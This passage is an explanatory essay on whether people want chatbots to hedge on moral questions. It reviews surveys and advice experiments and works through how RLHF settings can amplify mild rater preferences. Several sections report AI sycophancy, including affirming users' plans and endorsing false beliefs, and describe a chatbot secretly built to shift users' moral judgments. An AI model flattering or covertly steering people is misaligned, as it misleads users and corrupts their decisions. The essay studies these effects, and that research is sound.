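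Even in politics, some people want a recommendation. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 33% of adults were likely to ask AI which candidate best matched their views in the November 2026 elections. That question calls for a definite answer, but one based on the user's views rather than the chatbot's. A chatbot could answer the question about the till similarly, by asking how much the person values loyalty and honesty and then saying which choice fits. This would give the person a direct answer without the chatbot having to take a moral position of its own.

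### Judging answers to particular questions

When people are asked about general principles, they have to imagine what a chatbot would say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries actual answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. About a third of the participants lived in the US. Each person ranked four answers per prompt for five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

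The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high for the parts of the Spec about expressing uncertainty and being objective, and lower for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The participants seem to have broadly accepted OpenAI's approach to uncertainty, which also calls for confidence when the model has good grounds for it. The 80% figure covers many kinds of prompt, so it does not measure support for hedged moral answers. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the text.

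*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built from the same study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (the chatbot should avoid doing this) to 10 (the chatbot should do this). They could also add their own criteria.

For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, giving arguments for and against received positive ratings, while taking a clear, one-sided stance received negative ones. This fits the research on political slant, since the question is about economic policy. In another prompt, a manager who considered women too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria with positive ratings included both "a clear moral objection" to the discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded the manager. A chatbot can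 meet both criteria by calmly saying that the plan is wrong.

A third prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The researchers' condensed list of criteria included a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which is a moral verdict. Some participants may have used "neutral" to describe how the chatbot should speak, not whether it should reach a conclusion. Or the condensed list may have combined the wishes of people who disagreed.

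Each of these examples is weak evidence on its own. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, so a positive rating can reflect one person's opinion. The condensed list for the hiring prompt kept a warning about legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype, but dropped the explicit moral objection. Still, the examples show that a group can ask for balance on one prompt and a moral judgment on another, which a survey with one general question about neutrality would miss.

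Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria predicted what people chose. They recruited 982 people, most of them from the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is not higher partly because people disagree, so no single set of criteria could predict everyone's choice. Still, a criterion such as "present both sides" is only a rough guide to which answer a given person will prefer.

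### Settled rules and difficult decisions

People may also distinguish between a chatbot that repeats an accepted moral rule and one that makes a moral decision. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, note that earlier research found people reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. In their five studies, people rated AI more favorably than humans for upholding existing moral rules, largely because they did not suspect AI of ulterior motives.

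If people make the same distinction in the question about the till, they might be happy for a chatbot to say the theft was wrong but less happy for it to decide what to do about the friend. This is only an extrapolation, because Nyilasy and colleagues were interested in tasks such as enforcing a company's ban on forced labor, and a person who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the final decision.

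People may want something different from an AI when they face a dilemma themselves. Someone answering a survey about chatbots has to think about what chatbots should say to everyone, including strangers who might follow bad advice. Survey respondents don't suffer if the answer is useless, so they may favor caution. Someone whose friend is stealing has to decide what to do at work the next day, and may have little patience for a list of considerations. But survey respondents could also be the ones who prefer blunt verdicts, since these are easier to admire when they concern someone else's friend.

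A more informative survey would describe the theft and ask people whether they wanted a recommendation, a list of considerations or no answer. It would then ask the same about an election, and compare people who had recently faced a similar dilemma with people who had not.

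## Experiments on moral advice: what people rate highly and what they follow

Researchers could test whether people like hedged moral answers by showing them a hedged and a direct answer to the same question and asking which is better. Experiments like this are hard to find, and there may be none that use moral advice from chatbots. Existing studies compare AI and human advisers, recommendations with and without reasons, and people who take sides and people who refuse to. These studies provide only indirect evidence about hedging, and some of their results seem to conflict because they measured different things.

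Suppose a chatbot tells someone to report a friend who takes money from the till. The person might like the answer because it is kind or well written. They might trust it because they think the adviser is honest and competent. Or they might follow it, by reporting the friend or at least becoming more willing to. People sometimes follow advice they rated poorly or admire advice without acting on it. A rater who picks the better of two answers is mostly expressing liking, perhaps mixed with trust, so the choice is weak evidence of what the rater would do.

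It also matters whether the judge is the person who asked for advice. Paid raters, like survey respondents, usually read the question as outsiders and never learn how things turned out. They might reward an answer for being fair to everyone, while the person asking may want approval for a plan they have already made. Most of the experiments below used outsiders.

### People who won't take sides

The closest thing to a direct test with chatbots is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026). Participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, disagreed with them or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the disagreeing one. Only the disagreeing chatbot did clearly worse than the others. One participant distrusted it because it had switched to their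 opinion after a single challenge, so too much candor was not always the problem. These people were preparing for a debate, though, and a balanced list of arguments is more useful for that than for deciding whether to report a friend.

People are harsher on a person who stays neutral. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) describes 11 experiments with 4,383 participants. In one, 401 people read about a businessman who was considering a run for office. A reporter asked him whether football players should have to stand for the national anthem. He either said that the issue was complex and he couldn't take a side, or openly contradicted his audience. On a seven-point scale, trust in him averaged 3.48 when he stayed neutral and 5.39 when he took a side. Even participants who shared the audience's view trusted him more when he contradicted it (5.01 against 3.25).

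Silver and Shaw also tested this with real money. They had 402 people state a view on gun ownership and then choose a partner for a game in which each player could cooperate or betray the other. About 61% chose a partner who had openly disagreed with them over one who had declined to take a side. When Silver and Shaw assigned the partners in a similar experiment, participants again trusted the neutral partner less than the one who disagreed with them, but they cooperated with the two about equally often (70.5% of the time with the neutral partner and 72.7% with the other).

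People seem to distrust neutral speakers because they suspect them of hiding something. The same evasive answer made a speaker seem conservative in front of a liberal audience and liberal in front of a conservative one. The distrust disappeared when the speaker seemed to hold a genuine middle position or had nothing to gain by avoiding the question.

It is unclear which of these cases a chatbot resembles. Someone who asks it about the till probably won't suspect it of siding with thieves, but might suspect its developer of trying to stay out of trouble. However, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people suspect AI of ulterior motives less than they suspect humans.

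Another of Silver and Shaw's experiments tested a response closer to a both-sides answer. They asked 548 people to imagine a new acquaintance joining a group of friends who shared the participant's view on gun control. The acquaintance either disagreed openly or declined to take a side, sometimes giving a reason. Participants rated how trustworthy and well informed the acquaintance seemed on seven-point scales.

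| What the acquaintance said | Trust | Seemed informed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagreed | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declined: doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Declined: good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declined: avoids politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declined: no reason given | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Seeing good arguments on both sides cost the acquaintance some trust compared with open disagreement, but made them seem better informed. Psychologists often express such gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings (their standard deviation). Here d was 0.28 for trust and 0.39 for knowledge. If the ratings follow a bell curve, d can be converted into the chance that a random person who saw one answer rated it higher than a random person who saw the other:

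P = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The open opponent would be rated more trustworthy about 58% of the time, and the person who saw both sides would be rated more knowledgeable about 61% of the time. These are mild preferences in opposite directions. If the same held for chatbots, asking raters which answer was more trustworthy could produce a reward model that favored verdicts, while asking which was better informed could produce one that favored both-sides answers.

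The comparison is rough because the acquaintance only mentioned that good arguments existed, whereas a chatbot would list them. Participants also disagreed with the verdict, and one they agreed with would presumably have done better.

Newer research also finds that staying neutral hurts a person's reputation, but by less. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) reports on 11 studies by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues. In one, 600 people rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about increasing immigration. They rated the neutral colleague about as poorly as one they disagreed with, not worse. In another, 605 people imagined a dinner guest's reaction to a proposed drug injection site, and judged a neutral guest more strategic, apathetic and indecisive than one who took a side.

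The opposite was true of chatbots' political answers, which people trusted more when researchers made them neutral. People may expect a friend or a politician to have convictions but expect a commercial product not to push any. If so, they might forgive a chatbot for a neutral answer about the till but resent the same answer from a coworker.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Hedging can express doubt about the world or doubt about oneself, and people react to these differently. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, often in sports, and either rated it or chose between advisers. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others gave the Cubs a 57% chance or called them the more likely winner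 (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

Participants marked down advisers who said they were unsure, but not those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

People can also be more likely to follow advice that expresses uncertainty. In later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, they were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

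In the till case, this suggests people might accept "Report it, unless you could be wrong about what you saw" more readily than "I'm not sure, but I think you should report it." OpenAI's request for epistemic humility could have led raters to reward either kind of answer. But a forecast turns out right or wrong, and people know how to use a 57% chance. It is harder to say what a 57% chance that reporting a friend is right would mean, and there is no announced result to check it against.

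In at least one non-moral task, hedging made people less likely to accept what an AI told them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers hedged all the wrong statements and no others. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the system instead hedged according to its own estimate of its uncertainty, about three in ten hedges were on correct statements. Acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%, though the differences in this version of the experiment were not statistically reliable. People seem to treat a hedge as a warning, which helps them if the chatbot hedges the statements that are wrong. If raters reward hedging everywhere, the warning would no longer help people tell which statements to doubt.

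### Following a recommendation without reasons

When people follow moral advice, the recommendation seems to matter more than the argument for it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o write four sentences in favor of either the generous or the selfish choice. Participants, all in the UK, used a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous) to mark what the person should do.

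In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Half believed it came from ChatGPT and half believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Judgments were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice, and the supposed source made no detectable difference. Participants still considered the philosopher more reliable, and more trustworthy when the advice was generous. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice.

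The second study found a clearer gap between trusting advice and following it. Landes and colleagues had 490 people talk to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave either sensible or useless advice during a practice phase. For example, when asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then saw the same advice on a test dilemma. People who had used the useless version trusted it much less and said they were less willing to follow it, but their judgments moved as much as those of people who had used the sensible version. The average shift across all groups was 18.5 points.

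Landes and colleagues had instructed the useless version not to take a stand, but the study isn't a clean test of hedging because the dancing and the potted plants would have lowered the ratings anyway. The final advice also contained a clear recommendation in both groups, so the study can't show how people respond to an answer without one.

The third study varied the reasons. AdviceAI told 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave them good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. Without reasons, the recommendation still moved judgments about 7 points toward selfishness. The average shift across the groups given good reasons and no reasons was 8.4 points, which implies a shift of about 10 points for good reasons. The study couldn't distinguish the difference between these two groups from chance, but good reasons may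 still have added a small effect. Absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points away from selfishness.

People rated AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none, and lowest when it gave absurd ones. Raters might therefore reward an answer for giving many good reasons on both sides, even though it lacks the recommendation that would have helped the person decide. Landes and colleagues didn't test that kind of answer.

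Krügel and colleagues reached a similar result with a more extreme dilemma, about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. In their experiment, *Justification optional*, 1,269 participants received advice with or without an ethical argument, which they believed came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whichever source they believed it came from. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. If they are right, a both-sides answer lacks the main attraction of moral advice, because the person still has to decide.

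People may also change their minds without liking an adviser any better. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly meant to change their judgments and others with a chatbot that wasn't. Only the persuasive chatbot shifted their judgments. The effects were large (d between 0.74 and 1.58) and grew over the next two weeks, but participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. The sample was small, and steering a conversation is different from openly giving a verdict. Still, asking raters which of these chatbots they liked more would not have revealed the influence.

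This influence gives developers a reason to want hedging regardless of what raters prefer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users judgment more than people think* reports that the researchers who ran an earlier experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice wanted chatbots either to decline such requests or to give balanced answers that describe all the possible attitudes. They doubted that this would fully work, because a chatbot can learn to recognize a famous philosophical puzzle but may miss a dilemma in an ordinary message. For example, a user could easily raise the question about the till as a complaint about work.

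### When outsiders compare AI and human answers

Outside raters often prefer AI moral advice to human advice, but the comparisons don't show that they approve of the chatbots' hedging. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 286 US adults, who judged ten pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by GPT-4 (PsyPost, *AI generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers study finds*). The answers explained why an action was morally right or wrong, so participants were favoring an AI that explained moral judgments rather than declining to make them. The study doesn't show that they preferred GPT-4 for its directness, because the human answers addressed the same question. The preference could reflect GPT-4's style, detail or reasoning.

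The same participants were not keen on consulting a chatbot for moral advice themselves. Their willingness to consider it averaged 2.38 on a scale where 3 meant "somewhat". Landes and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated AI advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's. Ratings of thoughtfulness and correctness may favor different answers about the till, since an answer can seem thoughtful by listing considerations but must reach a conclusion to be correct.

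Researchers at the Wharton School found a similar gap between what people say and what they choose. They compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to Penn Today, members of the public who didn't know the source preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. A second study, described by Knowledge at Wharton, divided nearly 650 people into three groups. One group read only the dilemma and said whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72% said they would not prefer an AI response. People's general attitude to AI is evidently a poor guide to how they will judge a particular answer.

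Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted human advisers more than AI ones that gave the same advice. People also distrusted utilitarian advisers, who judge actions by their overall consequences and may accept harm to a few people for the greater good. They especially distrusted AI that relied on utilitarian principles. The research consisted of four studies with over 2,600 participants, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*.

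This creates a problem for any experiment that compares one verdict with one hedged answer. A rater may pick the hedged answer because they dislike that verdict or the principle behind it, rather than because they like hedging. Landes and colleagues' participants thought the generous advice twice as good as the selfish advice, though both were equally direct. A fair test would need to include a verdict in favor of reporting the friend, a verdict against it and a hedged answer, and to record what each participant already believed.

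### Advice on a real decision

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about people making a decision of their own. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

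The AI gave more direct advice than the human advisers, suggesting an amount in 64% of conversations compared with their 33%. It also gave reasons for its recommendation more often. On seven-point scales, people rated the AI as more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35, d = 0.92) and more convincing (5.01 against 3.45, d = 0.91). These ratings suggest that people did not strongly dislike direct advice from a machine.

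However, the AI also wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts about the charity, and either difference could explain the ratings. The human advisers were strangers doing a paid task, and some gave short, low-effort replies. Only 64% of the people who had talked to a human believed that they had, though the main results held when the researchers looked only at those who believed it.

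None of this changed what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Nor did people reliably change their donations more when an adviser had named a preferred amount. These results may differ from those of Landes and colleagues because their participants moved a slider about someone else's laptop, while these people were deciding about money they might win. These people had also stated a preference before the chat, and it strongly predicted their final choice. Someone who has already decided to protect the friend may enjoy a frank conversation about the till without changing their mind.

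The AI was also more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It affirmed the person's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. It never challenged a plan outright, and human advisers did so only 3% of the time. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations, it suggested definite amounts that depended heavily on whom it was talking to and averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

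Sycophancy could also explain why people like an answer, whether it is hedged or candid. Suppose the person asking about the till says they would rather keep quiet. The chatbot might reply, "That's understandable, and loyalty matters." This sounds supportive and takes a position, but the chatbot might have given the opposite advice to someone who planned to report the friend. An answer that presents both sides can appeal for the same reason if the person mainly notices the side they already favored.

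Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on the AI. They also found that AI was more sycophantic than humans, but Maier and colleagues object that nearly all of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Maier and colleagues compared AI with live human advisers instead and still found a large gap.

How much people value agreement is less certain. Among Maier and colleagues' participants who talked to the AI, those who considered it more sycophantic also trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.22) and felt less manipulated (−0.41), but did not find it noticeably more convincing. These are correlations, and people who trusted the AI for other reasons may have read more agreement into its replies.

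In one experiment, people even preferred an adviser who disagreed with them, as long as the adviser shared their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a parent who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and time with the children. An adviser could recommend family time because children need their parents, recommend it because turning down this promotion leaves room for a bigger offer later, or recommend the promotion because the money would support the family.

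Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of the choice the researchers had inferred from those values. This adviser received 40% of selections, about 8 percentage points more than the one that matched both their values and the inferred choice. Participants may have wanted a challenge from someone who understood them, or they may not have agreed with the inferred choice. All of the replies were confident, so participants could not choose a hedged one. They could decline to use any adviser for later tasks, and did so in 12% of choices when they would only consult the AI and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

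### When people would rather not choose

The evidence so far suggests that people are comfortable with direct advice but often reluctant to make hard moral decisions themselves. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and nine language models chose which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as a request for more information, made little difference overall.

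The models' answers were also more uniform than people's when there was no coin. Across 14 pairs of patients, about 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for eight of the models. Dickerson and colleagues argue that such uniformity hides reasonable disagreement and makes one option look authoritative. On this view, some hedging would make a chatbot's moral answers more like people's.

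This seems to conflict with van Nuenen's finding that chatbots hedge more than people about relationships. The format probably explains much of the difference, because the models had to report a choice in a set form that left no room for caveats, as in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Flipping a coin is also different from wanting an adviser who hedges. A person may refuse to decide which stranger gets a kidney because they don't want to be responsible for the other patient's death. Someone who feels that way about their own dilemma might be especially glad to have an adviser decide for them, as Krügel and colleagues suggest. A rater neither makes the decision nor lives with it, but by choosing a direct answer they endorse a judgment about someone else's life, and that may bring back some of the reluctance.

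Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, including their coin flips. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, and all of them did afterward. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

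## How a slight preference can become a uniform habit

In the experiments on moral advice that allow an estimate, people's preferences between taking a side and seeing both sides were mild, at around 60 to 40. A chatbot that hedges on nearly every moral question may still have been trained with a reward model that reflected people's preferences accurately, because the last stage of training can turn a slight preference into nearly uniform behavior.

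### From 55% to 96%

Suppose raters compare a both-sides answer to the question about the till with a direct verdict. The two answers are equally good in every other way, and 55% of raters choose the both-sides answer. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, which links scores to choices, a faithful reward model scores it higher by

gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The developer then trains the chatbot against these scores, starting from the model produced by the example-answer stage. The standard objective is to maximize

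average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is zero if the chatbot gives each answer as often as the starting model did, and it grows as the frequencies differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence, so a lower β lets training move the chatbot further from the starting model to increase reward.

With only two kinds of answer, the one unknown is h, the share of answers that are hedged. If h₀ is the starting model's share, the average reward is h × gap plus a constant, and the divergence is

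h ln(h / h₀) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

h / (1 − h) = h₀ / (1 − h₀) × exp(gap / β)

So training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(gap/β). The table shows the result for a starting model that hedges 30% of the time, first with the 55% preference and then with a 90% preference, where the gap is 2.20.

| β | Hedged answers if 55% of raters prefer them | Hedged answers if 90% prefer them |
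|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 96% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the first chatbot hedges less often than raters would choose because its starting model rarely hedged. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the standard objective reproduces the share of raters who prefer each answer if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equally often, which no real language model does. With no penalty for diverging from the starting model, a 51% majority is enough to make the chatbot give the same answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's preference disappears, and stress that it can happen even with a perfect reward model.

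At low β, a weak preference and a strong one are hard to tell apart from a chatbot's answers. With β at 0.05, the first chatbot would still give a direct answer about four times in 100, but in about one in eight tests of 50 questions it would give none.

Exaggeration is even harder to detect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to β. A reward model might double the gap, as if 60% of raters had chosen the both-sides answer. At β = 0.1, it would produce a chatbot that hedges 96% of the time, the same rate the faithful reward model produces at β = 0.05. An outsider could not distinguish the two chatbots by questioning them, however many questions they asked. They would need the reward model's scores, or both β and the starting model's rate of hedging.

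### Small leans and where they come from

At low β, the direction of a preference matters more than its size. If 45% of raters, instead of 55%, chose the both-sides answer, the gap would be −0.20, and at β = 0.05 the chatbot would hedge less than 1% of the time.

A difference that small could be due to chance. By the earlier estimate, InstructGPT's raters may have made only about 73 useful comparisons between hedged and direct moral answers. Even if raters were evenly divided, the share choosing hedged answers in 73 comparisons would be at least five points away from 50% about a third of the time. A reward model fitted to such a chance difference could start a habit that raters as a group did not want.

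The lean could also come from a minority of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar calculation for raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. If the shift affects a fifth of all judgments and moves them 15 points toward one kind of answer, an even split becomes 53–47 and the gap becomes 0.12. At β = 0.1, that would raise hedging from 30% to 59%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not average out the shift, because it pushes in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration and say the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured.

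It is debatable whether a uniform answer is a fault. If 55% of people prefer the both-sides answer, a chatbot that always gives it satisfies 55% of them. A chatbot that hedges 55% of the time, at random, satisfies only 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²). A developer who wants to please as many people as possible on each question should accept the uniform habit. Critics can object that the other 45% never get the answer they prefer unless they ask for it, and that the uniform habit looks to users like a firm preference when raters were nearly split.

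Xiao and colleagues take the second view and propose replacing the divergence penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, this makes the chatbot's shares match the reward model's. Their first version sometimes produced garbled text, such as an answer that kept repeating the word "thank". They then limited the term to answers that the starting model considered reasonably likely. The revised version reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% for one small model and 41% for another.

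### Keeping the best of several answers

Meta's simpler method, in which the chatbot writes several answers and learns from the highest-scoring one, can have an even stronger effect. Suppose the starting model writes 16 answers, each with a 30% chance of being hedged, and every hedged answer scores slightly higher than every direct one. The winner is then hedged unless all 16 answers are direct:

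1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7%

The size of the gap makes no difference here. A reward model that scored hedged answers 0.001 higher would select the same answers as one that scored them 2 higher.

Repeating the method compounds the effect. Choosing the best of four answers raises hedging from 30% to 76%. If the chatbot learns to hedge at that rate, repeating the process raises the share to 99.7%. Touvron and colleagues trained successive versions of Llama 2 this way. They selected answers only from the largest model and trained the smaller ones on them, so a habit of the largest model could spread to the rest.

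However, the 99.7% figure depends heavily on the answers being otherwise equal. Real answers also differ in accuracy, detail and style, and any of these may determine which one scores highest. If these other qualities spread the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and hedging adds 0.20, the best of 16 is hedged only about 38% of the time, which is slightly more often than the starting model's answers are.

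Meta's later versions also used the standard objective, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These values don't fit directly into the worked example, though they look low enough to make almost any preference uniform. Meta rescaled the scores first, which could make a gap of 0.20 larger or smaller. It also stopped training after 200 to 400 rounds, probably well before the chatbot reached the formula's solution. Xiao and colleagues note that when a reward model's scores are poorly calibrated, β may partly correct their scale, in which case a value below 1 need not distort preferences much.

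### How Meta's margins widened the gap

So far the reward model has been faithful. Meta's change to the training penalty, which was meant to separate strong preferences from weak ones, can also widen the gap within the reward model itself. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin, m, from the chosen answer's lead:

penalty = −ln σ(chosen score − rejected score − m)

Here σ is the logistic function. With a margin of 1, the chosen answer has to lead by 1 more point to get the same low penalty. Meta used larger margins when raters had marked their choice as clearly better.

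When raters disagree, the majority and the minority pull the gap in opposite directions, and the best-fitting gap is where the two pulls balance. A margin makes each pull weaken more slowly as the gap changes, so they balance further toward the majority's choice. If raters split 55–45, adding a margin of 1 to each choice raises the best-fitting gap from 0.20 to 0.37. At β = 0.1, that would raise hedging from 76% to 95%.

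Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins. The table shows the gap each set would produce for a 55–45 split if raters on both sides marked their choice the same way.

| Rating | Small margin | Resulting gap | Large margin | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.37 | 3 | 1.55 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

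A gap of 1.55 would normally mean that 83% of raters had chosen the both-sides answer. Here, it arises only if raters are almost evenly split and all feel strongly. Raters who hardly care whether an answer hedges would mostly use the lower ratings, which widen the gap only slightly or not at all.

The margins can also work against hedging, because they depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose 55% of raters find the both-sides answer slightly better and 45% find the direct verdict significantly better. With the large margins, the best-fitting gap is −0.21, so the reward model scores the verdict higher although most raters chose the other answer. Whether this misrepresents the raters depends on whether the developer wanted to count every vote equally or weight votes by strength of preference.

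In Meta's tests on its helpfulness reward model, the margins hardly affected overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without them, 63.0% with the small set and 62.9% with the large one. Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, so it would not reveal a score gap that favored the right answer but was too wide. The scores did change, splitting into a high cluster and a low one, and the large margins made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues recommended more work on calibrating the scores, because later training can be sensitive to such changes.

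### When the answers differ in other ways

The worked example assumes, for simplicity, that training reaches the best solution, that raters' preference is the same on every question, and, most importantly, that hedged and direct answers differ only in hedging.

If preferences vary by question, an accurate reward model need not produce a uniform habit. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the hedged answer on half of the questions, such as those about euthanasia, and 40% prefer it on the other half, such as those about the till. At β = 0.05, the chatbot would hedge almost always on the first half and almost never on the second. But a reward model trained on too few moral questions to learn the difference might apply the average preference, 55%, to all of them. The chatbot would then hedge 96% of the time on every question, including the half where most raters wanted a verdict.

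Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide a more general condition that doesn't require the answers to be otherwise equal. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but their first results hold for any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't. For hedging, let H be the average of exp(score/β) over the starting model's hedged answers, and D the same average over its direct ones. The change in the share of hedged answers is then

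h₀ (1 − h₀) (H − D) / (h₀H + (1 − h₀)D)

Hedging increases exactly when H is greater than D. The factor h₀(1 − h₀) is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never hedges, so the rate of hedging changes little unless H and D are very different. With the gap of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the expression gives the increase of 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

The average scores of the two kinds of answer are enough to predict which will become more common when training is weak, but under strong training the exponential gives great weight to the few best answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result, and the same can happen with hedging. Suppose all hedged answers score 0.2, while 95% of direct answers score 0 and the other 5% score 1. Raters would choose the hedged answer in about 54% of comparisons, and at β = 1 hedging would increase from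 30% to 33%. At β = 0.1, where training is stronger, hedging would fall to 0.3% because the chatbot would learn to write the direct answers that score 1. A mild preference for hedging can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never hedges, even with a faithful reward model.

Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they selected the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

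These percentages can't be applied to hedging, because a moral question often has no agreed answer to check against. The researchers also caution that they produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, so the reward models may have responded to style, including "reduced hedging". If so, reward models might sometimes favor directness.

### Where the preference must begin

Shapira and colleagues argue that training the chatbot can amplify a preference but can't create one, so the preference must already be in the reward model. They trace it to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can separate the two groups' average scores. If the Bradley–Terry rule correctly describes raters' choices and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap between these averages equals the average log-odds of raters' choices on the mixed pairs.

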